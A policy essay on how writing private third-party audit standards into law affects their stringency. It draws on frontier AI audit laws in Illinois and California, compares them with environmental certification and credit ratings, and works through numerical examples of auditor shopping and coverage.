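# Writing third-party AI safety audit standards into law, and what it does to their stringency

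## How a private audit standard becomes law

An audit standard sets out what a company has to do and, often, how an outside auditor should check that the company does it. Private bodies write many of these standards, including trade associations, professional societies, campaign groups and a few organizations that exist only to write standards. Companies follow them by choice, usually because customers value the certificate or because a credible private scheme may keep regulators away. Governments sometimes codify a private standard by giving it, or the private bodies that audit against it, a role in law. People disagree about how codification affects a standard. Some expect a law to lower the requirements to a level every company can meet, while others expect it to reach companies that would never have volunteered and to punish those that fail to comply.

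The disagreement now matters for AI because in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that train the most capable models. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither required an independent audit when Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compared the three states.

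California began by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, under which a state agency will register people who sell certain AI audits and offer a higher, voluntary status to auditors with proven expertise. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the conditions for the higher status, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order soon brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Illinois had already made audits compulsory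 when he asked.

### Standards, audits and auditors

ISO 14001, a standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment, is a useful example for introducing the terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, adopted it in 1996. Coglianese's *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* traces its design to a model that engineers call "plan-do-check-act": managers set a goal, write procedures for reaching it, monitor whether staff follow them, and adjust. The standard is voluntary. The managers of a paint factory that used it would work out which operations pollute, choose a target for solvent fumes, put somebody in charge, measure the fumes, and correct what goes wrong.

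In this example, ISO 14001 is the standard, and its individual requirements, such as that the factory monitor its performance, are the criteria. The factory or a customer can check whether the factory meets them, but a third-party audit is done by a body that is neither. If the auditor finds that the factory meets the criteria, it issues a formal statement saying so, called a certification. Certification covers the future as well as the day of the visit, so the certifier has to keep coming back. Accreditation means that another body has examined the certifier and approved it as competent for the job. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014), a law professor's survey of eight US federal programmes that rely on private inspectors, takes most of these definitions from ISO's rulebooks. In hospitals, "accreditation" instead means approval of the hospital itself.

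The factory also pays its certifier. Meidinger (2001), in *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, compares certifiers with administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies. Meidinger finds this payment perhaps the most striking difference between the two, and it leaves a certifier's independence always open to challenge.

Meidinger distinguishes standards that require a firm to have a working management system from standards that set a level of performance for every firm. ISO 14001 is the first kind. It sets no limit on emissions, so a factory that chooses a weak target and manages it well can pass. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, sets performance standards. Its rules require forest managers to conserve biological diversity, soils and water, and regional versions turn those requirements into concrete indicators.

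An audit of a frontier AI developer resembles the ISO 14001 audit more than the FSC one. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded the signed law, requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. The auditor first examines which model capabilities the company regards as potentially catastrophic and what it does when a model comes close to them. The auditor then reviews the tests the company ran before releasing a model or using it heavily in-house, along with the results. The audit also covers security, especially the protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. Finally, the auditor examines the internal controls that make a senior person responsible for these areas and give that person the power to act. The audit clause does not require the auditor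 to run its own tests on the model.

### Six routes into law

McAllister calls the public use of private regulation "harnessing" and distinguishes strong forms from weak ones. In a strong form, private work replaces work that a government would otherwise have to do. In a weak form, the law only rewards the private work, as when the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces the penalty for a company that finds its own violations through an environmental audit. The six routes below run from strong to fairly weak. They also differ in who can change the criteria afterwards, which matters because an AI safety test may become useless within a year.

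A legislature or agency can turn a private standard into regulation by taking the text, editing it as much or as little as it likes, and issuing it as a public rule. Meidinger recounts that when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration opened in 1971, it quickly made a large body of voluntary workplace standards binding. Congress had directed it to do so for its first two years, except where a standard would not make workers safer. The Department of Agriculture similarly sets the criteria for the US organic food label, though private certifiers still check compliance. Meidinger found that officials vary widely in how carefully they adopt private standards, with some reviewing and amending the text and others not. Once they have issued the rule, only the government can change it. Even if the private body publishes a better edition the following year, the law stays the same until the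 agency completes a new rulemaking, a process that McAllister notes scholars describe as ossified.

Incorporation by reference is a quicker method, in which the law names a private document and gives it legal force without reproducing it. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission requires petrol stations to post octane ratings and refers to an American Society for Testing and Materials standard for measuring them. By 2013, McAllister reports, federal regulations incorporated more than 9,500 private standards this way. A static reference names one edition, so the criteria don't change until officials update the reference. A dynamic reference follows the current edition, so the private body can change a legal duty by revising its own document. The Brazilian state of Acre did something similar when it required FSC certification to practise forestry, since the FSC decides what its certificate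 requires.

Dynamic references raise a constitutional problem in the United States because courts generally read the nondelegation doctrine as barring legislatures from handing their lawmaking power to private actors. Meidinger's simplest remedy is for the legislature to review the standard and enact it as its own, though the reference is then no longer dynamic. He thinks it might also be enough for the legislature to keep a power of review and let courts hear challenges. With both kinds of reference, anyone who wants to read what the law requires may have to buy a copy of the standard from the organisation that wrote it, because many private standards are under copyright.

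Federal policy still pushes agencies to borrow private standards. In 1982 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Circular A-119, which directed them to rely on voluntary standards whenever that was feasible and lawful. Congress made this preference law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies unless that would be impractical or conflict with other law. The Act formally covers technical matters, such as a product's size or strength, and not broader regulatory goals. McAllister observes that agencies rely on it for both, and Meidinger points out that it never defines "technical standard".

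"Consensus" has a procedural meaning here. The American National Standards Institute, which approves standards writers in the United States, requires them to admit everyone a standard directly affects, keep any single interest from dominating, answer written objections and hear appeals. It does not require unanimity, and it can do little about who has the time and money to take part. McAllister cites a 1990 comparison of public and private safety standards by the political scientist Ross Cheit, who found that private standard setting may be "controlled by those who want the least done". If that is right, the private process can produce a weak standard before any law adopts it.

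Deemed status leaves both the criteria and the checking to private bodies. The law sets a requirement and treats any company approved by a recognised private body as having met it. American hospitals have qualified for Medicare payments in this way since 1965. The European Union has a similar system for product safety. EU directives set "essential requirements", European standards bodies write the technical detail, and the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the detail has met the requirements. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but it then risks costly tests to prove that its product is safe. The private body can revise the detailed criteria when it likes, but the government controls recognition and can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Congress used this power in 2008 when it ended the main hospital accreditor's automatic recognition and made it apply for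 approval.

California's new laws take a different route, the licensing or registration of auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in the state to register from January 2029. An audit is covered if it concerns controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a higher tier, the independent verification organisation (IVO). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also review its conditions regularly and set up a procedure for suspending an auditor. But applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The state can therefore change what it takes to become an IVO, while the auditors largely set the standards for judging AI systems and must report on their standards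 and methods each year. In many of the federal programmes in McAllister's survey, by contrast, the agency sets the criteria, for medical devices or energy-saving appliances for example, and outsources only the checking.

A private standard can also gain legal weight in court without a regulator adopting it. In the strong version, a statute creates a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability because it passed an audit or followed a standard. SB 813 contains a much weaker version. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A standard can also carry weight without a statute. American tort law requires people to take reasonable care, and Meidinger predicted that an injured neighbour would one day argue that a chemical plant had breached this duty by not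 having an ISO 14001 system. An Ontario court had already rejected a firm's due diligence defence because the firm had not obtained industry certification. A voluntary standard can therefore bind companies that never joined. The private body can revise the criteria freely, and a judge or jury then decides in each case how much they count. A legislature can also narrow a safe harbour it has granted.

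Skadden reports that Illinois requires the audit to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and leaves practitioners to fill in what that means. There is a precedent in company accounts, where federal securities rules require "generally accepted accounting principles" that the accounting profession largely writes itself. Such a phrase lets the profession change the content of the legal duty without asking the legislature, and a court gets a say only if somebody brings a dispute. This works tolerably well where a profession has written its principles down. AI auditors are at a much earlier stage, as California's need for expert advice on whether to define an adequate audit suggests. The Illinois phrase also governs how the auditor works, not how safe the developer has to be.

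### What "stringent" means

People who argue about whether a law weakened a standard are often measuring different things, because a regime can be strict or lax in four separate ways.

When most people think of stringency, they think of the criteria, meaning what the company must do or achieve. Membership also matters, since a regime is more demanding when it covers more companies and when it admits fewer auditors. Depth of checking ranges from a company's own tests, through tests in an approved laboratory, to repeated inspection by an approved certifier. Inspections can also be shallow. McAllister cites an observer of garment factory audits in Asia who found that inspectors from a major firm came briefly and interviewed too few people. Finally, stringency depends on what happens when a company fails. In most private schemes the only formal sanction is loss of the certificate, and even that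 can be rare. McAllister could find few if any companies that had lost their status under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, in 25 years.

A law can raise one part of a standard's stringency while lowering another. Imagine that 20 paint factories hold a voluntary certificate that requires them to cut solvent fumes by half, and that auditors spend five days at each. Parliament then makes the certificate compulsory for all 200 paint factories and adds a fine for failure, but lowers the required cut to a quarter to spare the smaller firms. The auditors now have ten times as many sites to visit, so they spend two days at each. The law has increased the standard's membership and consequences, but weakened its criteria and reduced the depth of its audits.

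The law requires a smaller cut from each factory than the voluntary scheme but covers more factories, so its effect on the air depends on how many comply. If each factory emits 10 tonnes a year and does exactly what the certificate requires, the voluntary scheme removes 20 × 5 = 100 tonnes and the law removes 200 × 2.5 = 500. But if the shorter visits let most factories cheat, and only 40 of the 200 make the required cut, the law removes 40 × 2.5 = 100 tonnes, the same as the voluntary scheme.

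Research on the European Union supports assessing these effects separately. *Disaggregating public‐private governance interactions* (Renckens, 2021) examines EU policy on organic farming and biofuels, two fields where private certifiers were active. It distinguishes four features of a private scheme in which a government can intervene: how the scheme sets standards, how it runs its procedures, what it signals along the supply chain, and what incentives companies have to comply. Renckens found that the relation between government and private schemes differed from one feature to another and changed over time. His list sorts the places where governments intervene, while the four counts above sort the results, but in both cases a single overall verdict on a law can hide changes that cancel out.

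An earlier book, *Private Governance and Public Authority* (Renckens 2020), makes a simpler distinction between two kinds of intervention. In standards regulation, the public authority writes its own definition of what the label means, such as what counts as sustainable production. Procedural regulation governs how the private schemes organise themselves. Renckens argues that the EU intervened in organic farming and biofuels, but not in fair trade and fisheries, because of differences in how much domestic benefit it saw in setting a product apart from its rivals and in how fragmented the market of private schemes had become.

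By that division, an agency that rewrites a private standard as its own rule is doing standards regulation, and California's two auditor laws are almost entirely procedural. Illinois's engrossed bill mixes the two. It lists the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, bars auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is too much.

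## The view that codification weakens standards

The view that codification weakens standards rests on several independent arguments. Legislators may weaken the criteria while bargaining over them, or an agency may weaken them in later revisions. Auditors may check less carefully once the law guarantees them customers. A law can also stop anyone else from demanding stricter audits. Each argument depends on conditions that only some audit laws meet.

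### A law has to suit reluctant companies

A private body that writes a voluntary standard can ignore the companies that dislike it. In the paint example, it can write for the 20 willing factories, and the other 180 have little reason to object because they can stay out. Once a legislature proposes to make the standard compulsory, those 180 must comply or fight the proposal. Some would have to close, and legislators represent the towns where they operate. The legislature therefore lowers the criteria until most factories can meet them, or writes the law so that it exempts many of them.

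In 2021, New York City required audits of AI tools used in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. The bargaining argument would lead us to expect laws this narrow, but careless drafting can produce them too.

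A legal duty may also change how companies treat the audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Companies presumably volunteer for audits in the hope of gaining something, but may just want to finish an audit that the law requires.

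The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash use club theory to explain why volunteers accept strict criteria, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) and related work. A club good is something that members can share without using it up and can keep outsiders from enjoying, like an uncrowded private swimming pool. In a voluntary certification programme, the club good is a reputation. Customers can't see how a factory runs, but they can see that it holds the certificate, and they think better of it for that reason. The reputation suffers if poor performers get in or members neglect their duties, so good performers have a selfish reason to want strict criteria and serious audits. However, they don't want the club to be too small, because few customers recognise a certificate that few companies hold.

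Compulsory membership undermines this. Suppose the certificate costs each of the 20 factories $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000 from customers who prefer cleaner paint. If all 200 factories must hold it, customers can no longer use it to identify the cleaner ones, and the extra $150,000 disappears. The 20 factories that used to defend the criteria would now save money if the criteria were weakened. Potoski and Prakash were writing about voluntary programmes, so this extends their theory and is not one of their findings.

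The bargaining argument depends on the law covering a large group of reluctant companies. It is much weaker if the law covers only a few rich ones, as in Illinois. Bargaining can even make standards stricter if the leading companies already meet the criteria and want their rivals to bear the same cost. The Illinois law has a different weakness: developers write their own safety frameworks, so one that wants an easier audit can promise less without having to persuade legislators.

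### The founders lose control of revisions

When an agency turns a private standard into a public rule, it also takes control of later revisions. The standard's founders, who may have cared about forests or factory workers, can now only comment on the agency's drafts like everybody else. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to comment on every draft for years. There may be far more people whom the rule protects, but each has too little at stake to do the same. Over several revisions, the criteria may drift towards what the companies want. Scholars call this capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

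CDT has raised this worry about AI audits. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a September 2026 CDT paper, which Bogen co-wrote, warns of capture and "regulatory moats", which are rules that protect established companies because newcomers can't afford to comply. The paper also observes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. So companies may influence which subjects an audit covers as well as how strictly it covers them. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

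AI regulation may be especially exposed to capture because so little about testing and risk is settled. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. An agency that can't easily tell a good test from a bad one will lean on people who know the models well, and many of them work for the developers.

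Rules can create high barriers to entry even when their safety criteria are low. A rule that requires a great deal of paperwork may ruin a start-up while requiring almost no safety work from an established company. The same can happen among auditors. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, the economist White (2009) warned that new rules for credit rating agencies would discourage new methods and probably create "a protective barrier around the incumbent credit rating agencies". The law professor Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited*, explains why such barriers matter for quality. If customers would find it hard to switch to another certifier, a dominant certifier can cut its effort until they are almost ready to leave. By this reasoning, a licensing system that admits very few auditors may still produce shallow checks.

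This argument assumes that the founders were stricter than the agency, which is plausible for a campaign group such as the Forest Stewardship Council but much less so for a trade association. If Ross Cheit was right that the companies that want the least done may control private standard setting, an agency that has to hear from the public could be an improvement. The founders also keep control of the criteria if the law uses a dynamic reference or gives deemed status to the companies they approve.

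### A required certificate sells whether or not it is informative

Customers normally buy a certificate because other people trust it. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy 1999) describes how the law gave borrowers another reason to buy credit ratings, the grades that private agencies give bonds according to how likely the borrower is to repay. American financial regulators wrote these grades into their rules, for instance by prohibiting banks from holding bonds that the agencies graded as "speculative". A borrower who wanted banks' money then needed a good grade even if no banker trusted it.

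Partnoy says that credit rating agencies sell borrowers a "regulatory license", meaning the right to legal treatment that depends on the rating. This right is valuable whether or not the rating is accurate. He argues that the agencies shifted from selling information to selling these licences, which was far more lucrative. They also faced little competition, because the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised only a handful of agencies.

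Partnoy argues that from the mid-1970s ratings became less informative while the agencies prospered. The theory is meant to explain why, since a firm whose product gets worse usually loses customers. The agencies often cut a grade only after the bad news was public. In October 1998 the quality and liquidity of most bonds fell sharply, but most ratings did not change. Thomas McGuire, an executive at the rating agency Moody's, said in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings had caused a "chronic sickness". Partnoy finds it odd that a Moody's executive would attack rules that protected the firm from competition, and suggests that Moody's may have expected to do even better without them.

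The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Investors might have kept buying ratings out of habit, or because their own contracts referred to them. The same logic could apply to AI audits in Illinois, where every large developer will have to buy one each year, even if nobody finds the last one useful. The effect should be much weaker in California, where audits are voluntary.

Partnoy proposed deleting ratings from the rules and using credit spreads instead. A credit spread is the extra interest investors demand for holding a risky bond rather than a safe one, so regulators can use it to measure risk without relying on an agency that sells ratings. AI safety has no equivalent market price, so a regulator that stopped relying on private auditors would have to test the models itself, find another measure, or go without one.

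Partnoy's mechanism is weaker when someone other than the regulator reads the certificate and can punish a misleading one, as an insurer might by refusing cover. It is also weaker if the law requires a company to publish its audit, whatever the result, but not to pass it. The company still has to buy the audit, but the auditor has less to gain by selling it a favourable verdict.

### Companies choose the lenient auditor

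If the law approves several auditors and lets companies choose among them, the lenient ones have an advantage. Suppose an AI developer has to pass an audit every year, and failing would cost it $20 million in delayed sales. A strict auditor charges $1 million and fails 30% of its clients. A lenient one charges $2 million and fails 5%. The developer's expected cost is the fee plus the chance of failure times the cost of failure:

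- Strict auditor: $1m + 0.30 × $20m = $7m
- Lenient auditor: $2m + 0.05 × $20m = $3m

The developer picks the lenient auditor even though it charges twice as much, and the lenient auditor could raise its fee to almost $6 million before losing the client. If failure cost only $4 million, the two auditors would be equally attractive, each with an expected cost of $2.2 million. In this example, a legislature that raises the penalty for failure without controlling the choice of auditor makes leniency more valuable, and audits may become laxer as a result.

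The result is worse if a developer can hide a failed audit and try again. Assume the strict auditor would fail every developer that the lenient one would. A developer can then go to the strict auditor first and pay for the lenient one only if it fails the first audit, at an expected cost of $1m + 0.30 × $2m + 0.05 × $20m = $2.6m. The strict auditor gets some business this way, but its findings don't affect who is certified.

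The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology wants users to adopt it and can seek an endorsement from one of several certifiers. Some certifiers care more about owners and others more about users, and the users know this about each certifier. The owner therefore picks the friendliest certifier whose endorsement users will still believe. An owner with a weak product has to go to a tougher certifier, because a friendly one's endorsement wouldn't convince users.

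Sceptical users limit how far an owner can shop for leniency. In the example above, suppose customers pay extra only to a developer that has passed the strict audit. The developer passes that audit 70% of the time, so it will choose the strict auditor once the extra sales are worth more than $4 million ÷ 0.70, or about $5.7 million. A law can remove this limit by accepting a certificate from any approved auditor on equal terms, because the developer then has to convince only the regulator.

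The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, applies the argument to government-licensed AI auditors. He expects them to provide the minimum the government defines and to compete on speed and cost, much as the rating agencies did before the 2008 crash. He also doubts that customers would push for stricter audits. Building owners want strict fire codes because their own buildings would burn, but companies that buy AI may not bear the full cost of an accident. Some might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, taking it as a sign that the developer prioritizes product features.

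Auditors already describe pressure of this sort. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spoke of "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Many assessors are small, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that one may come to depend on a single developer's contracts, or that its staff may hold shares in a company they assess. These accounts are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that any auditor has softened a finding.

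This pressure existed before any state required an audit, because developers were already choosing their own evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) attributes the "lopsided power dynamic" partly to the lack of uniform rules. But a law that makes audits compulsory and still lets developers choose the auditor makes the problem more consequential.

The simplest way to stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor is to have someone else choose. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Pooled pay removes the pressure that comes from fees, but an evaluator who needs a developer's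 permission to see its models could still fear losing access. Scholl objects that random assignment gives auditors less reason to improve their methods, because they can't win clients by doing better work.

How an auditor is organised can also help. Barnett finds that nonprofits and partnerships, which limit how much profit managers and investors can take out, seem to fail less often as certifiers. METR's experience suggests that nonprofit status isn't enough if the auditor still needs the developer's cooperation. In a comment under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" because Redwood doesn't depend on them much. That independence is harder to keep in a compulsory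 audit, which requires access to the company's records.

### The law may forbid anything stricter

A weak law does limited damage if states can still add their own requirements and private bodies can still offer a tougher certificate. Club theory suggests that some companies would want such a certificate, since exceeding the legal minimum would again separate good performers from the rest. The damage is greater if the law sets a maximum as well as a minimum. In the United States, Congress can do this by pre-empting state law, so that federal rules displace state rules on the same subject.

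Companies have a respectable argument for federal pre-emption of state AI rules, because 50 sets of requirements can cost a great deal without making anybody safer. But pre-emption also makes the federal criteria matter more. If they are low, a stricter state can no longer make up for them or show that tougher ones are workable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would pre-empt some state AI law. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the newsletter writer amuse, describes the bill's pre-emption clause as targeted and subject to exceptions, so the clause's effect on stringency would depend on which state duties survive and what replaces the others.

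Under the US organic rules, a private certifier may not require more than the federal criteria for the use of its own seal, although a state may set stricter rules with federal approval. A safe harbour can discourage stricter audits without forbidding them. If passing the recognised audit fully protects a company from lawsuits, paying for a tougher one adds no legal protection. California's SB 813 mostly avoids this problem because it offers such weak protection.

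None of this applies to a law that sets only a minimum and leaves states and private bodies free to require more. Even then, a stricter certificate survives only if customers know it requires more than the legal one and are willing to pay for the difference.

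## The view that codification strengthens standards

A voluntary standard has no effect on companies that decline to follow it, and a company that neglects safety has little reason to sign up. People who favour codification argue that reaching these companies matters more than any loss of strictness among the volunteers. A law can require them to open their files to an auditor and fine them if they lie.

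*The Private Regulation of Global Corporate Conduct* (Vogel, 2006) examines voluntary codes on how multinational firms treat workers, communities and the environment. Firms that broke these codes faced social or financial penalties rather than legal ones. Vogel found that the codes had made some firms more accountable, but that their effect was uneven and limited. He concluded that they could not substitute for effective government, and that their long-term future depended on how far their standards and enforcement acquired legal status.

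Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied similar reasoning to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to test its models and release only those that pass. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic called this kind of testing insufficient because it relies on decisions that single companies make about themselves. It argued that testing would eventually have to apply to everyone developing frontier systems, as it does to makers of food, medicines, cars and aircraft.

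### An example with ten developers

In a hypothetical industry of ten AI companies, a private body scores each company's safety work from 0 to 100. Three meet its voluntary standard with scores of 80. The other seven ignore the standard and score 20. The average score is (3 × 80 + 7 × 20) ÷ 10 = 38.

A legislature now requires all ten companies to reach 50, far below the voluntary standard. If the three leaders drop to the legal minimum, the average becomes 50. If they stay at 80, it becomes (3 × 80 + 7 × 50) ÷ 10 = 59. The average rises in both cases because the other seven companies started so far below 50.

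Whether the leaders stay at 80 depends on why they reached it. A developer that wanted to stand out to customers may lose interest once every rival has a certificate, as club theory implies, but one that fears an accident will probably keep its precautions.

The gain also depends on how many of the ten companies the law covers. Suppose it covers the leaders, who fall to 50, and some of the others, who rise to 50, while the rest stay at 20. The average is then 20 plus 3 points for each covered company. With six companies covered, it is 38, the same as before the law. The law raises the average only if it covers more than six, and an exemption for small developers could easily keep it from covering that many.

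A simple average treats every developer as equally dangerous. Now suppose the three leaders train the most capable models and carry 90% of the risk between them, while the other seven share the remaining 10%. Weighting the scores by risk gives a starting point of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, and the law looks much less attractive:

| | Average of the ten companies | Score weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
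| Before the law | 38 | 74 |
| Law, leaders slide to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Law, leaders stay at 80 | 59 | 77 |

Raising the seven to 50 adds only 3 points to the weighted score, while the leaders' fall from 80 to 50 subtracts 27. The law would do more harm than good if the leaders fell even slightly, to below about 77. Wider coverage therefore compensates much less for weaker criteria when a few companies carry most of the risk. With these scores, a law that pulls the leaders down to 50 does net harm whenever they carry more than half of the risk.

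The numbers are illustrative and leave out cheating, the cost of compliance and the chance that a weak developer becomes a leading one. Comparing average scores also assumes that risk averages out across developers. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe alone, the lowest score may matter more than the average, and the law raises the lowest score from 20 to 50 whatever the leaders do.

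The example also assumes that the voluntary score of 80 is accurate. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) cites growing evidence that private environmental codes typically do little or nothing to improve the environmental performance of the firms that join. If voluntary AI standards are similar, the leaders have less to lose from a law than their scores suggest.

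### Access to records and penalties for lying

The Illinois law covers only large frontier developers, which are the most likely to have a safety framework already. To strengthen standards for these developers, a law has to do more than make them adopt one.

Codification can give auditors a legal right of access. In a voluntary audit, the auditor sees only what the company agrees to show. Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee, which compared audit proposals in July 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would also give auditors access to a developer's staff and unredacted records. An auditor with such a right has less to fear from publishing an unwelcome finding, although a developer that chooses its own auditor can still hire a different one the next year.

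Access to documents is more limited than access to the model. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of recommendations mainly for the US federal government, proposes both. An evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models, and receive reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns freely, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

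Penalties matter because auditors depend partly on what companies tell them. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that misleads its auditor risks little more than losing its certificate, unless a general fraud law applies. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about safety compliance, required evaluations and required disclosures. It would also fine developers that skip evaluations or fail to report incidents, with penalties that increase with repeat offenses and global revenue. A fixed fine of $1 million, by contrast, would be only 0.005% of annual revenue for a $20 billion-a-year company.

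A law can also make it harder for a company to back out of its promises. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In a post on how it would comply, Anthropic argued that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments when models become more capable or competition intensifies. A developer can still weaken its framework openly, where customers, journalists and legislators can see the change.

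Finally, a law can subject auditors to inspection, as US law has done for auditors of company accounts since 2002. A private scheme can inspect its auditors too, but it can't fine one that refuses to cooperate.

### Why careful companies may want a strict law

A developer that tests its models thoroughly can lose business to a rival that skips the tests, charges less and releases sooner. If the careful developer spends $10 million a year on testing and its rival spends nothing, a law that requires each to do at least $6 million worth of testing cuts the difference in their spending from $10 million to $4 million. The careful developer can then keep its standards with less of a competitive disadvantage. It also has a reason to lobby for the law, and for stricter criteria than a reluctant company would accept.

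Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) used this incentive to challenge the belief that free trade drives countries to weaken their environmental and consumer rules. He coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of strict rules in a large, rich market to tighten rules elsewhere. Perkins and Neumayer explain that when a government with a large market adopts a strict product standard and bars imports that fail it, foreign manufacturers redesign their products to keep selling there. These manufacturers then find it cheaper to make one version for every market, and they would gain an advantage at home if their own government imposed the same standard on rivals that lack the technology, so they ask it for a stricter law.

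In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that met its tougher emission limits. Germany pressed the European Community for stricter limits, mainly because the German public was worried about acid rain, but its carmakers' head start over some European rivals considerably strengthened the government's support for them. Japanese consumers put pressure on manufacturers more directly. Campbell (1992) describes the public outcry in Japan when people learned that Toyota and Nissan were making cleaner cars for export than for the home market.

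The statistical evidence is more mixed. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries which exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Foreign investment in a country's car industry was also linked to stricter standards. These are associations, and Perkins and Neumayer chose car emissions partly because theory predicts an especially strong effect there. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared the overall cost of pollution control across US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* introduces a collection of ten essays on the subject, which reported some movement towards stricter rules but also continuing differences between countries.

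Recent AI laws fit the pattern in part. Illinois largely copied SB 53 and added the annual audit, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. But legislators may have borrowed a text that had already passed elsewhere, without any pressure from trade. The think tank CSIS reviewed state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law that mirrors the leading developers' practice can bring others up to their level and make it easier to notice if the leaders weaken their practices, but it doesn't require the leaders to do more.

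Illinois's audits may benefit people in other states even if no other state copies them. A carmaker can sell a clean engine in one state and a dirty one in another, but an AI developer would find it much harder to run separate security systems and lines of responsibility for each state. An auditor who finds a weakness during an Illinois audit may therefore also protect people in Texas.

### The threat of a law

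The prospect of codification may strengthen standards before any law passes. Vogel notes that many supposedly voluntary rules are voluntary in name only, because the state keeps the power to step in, and that firms developed some of their codes to avoid further regulation. If companies expect legislators to act when a voluntary standard visibly fails, they have a reason to keep its criteria credible and to expel members that ignore them.

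This gives companies an incentive to satisfy legislators, which may require less than keeping the public safe. The threat must also be credible. Vogel found that the global codes he studied typically had no state backing. In California, legislators removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from a 2025 law on companion chatbots before passing them, and a developer could reasonably have concluded that compulsory audits were some way off. The argument is also a stronger case for having a legislature that is ready to act than for passing any particular law. Once the law has passed, companies will feel the same pressure only if they expect the legislature to raise the minimum later.

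### Anthropic's case for compulsory testing

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the most prominent cases for putting third-party testing into law in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He argues that the risks are now clear. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models threaten cybersecurity.

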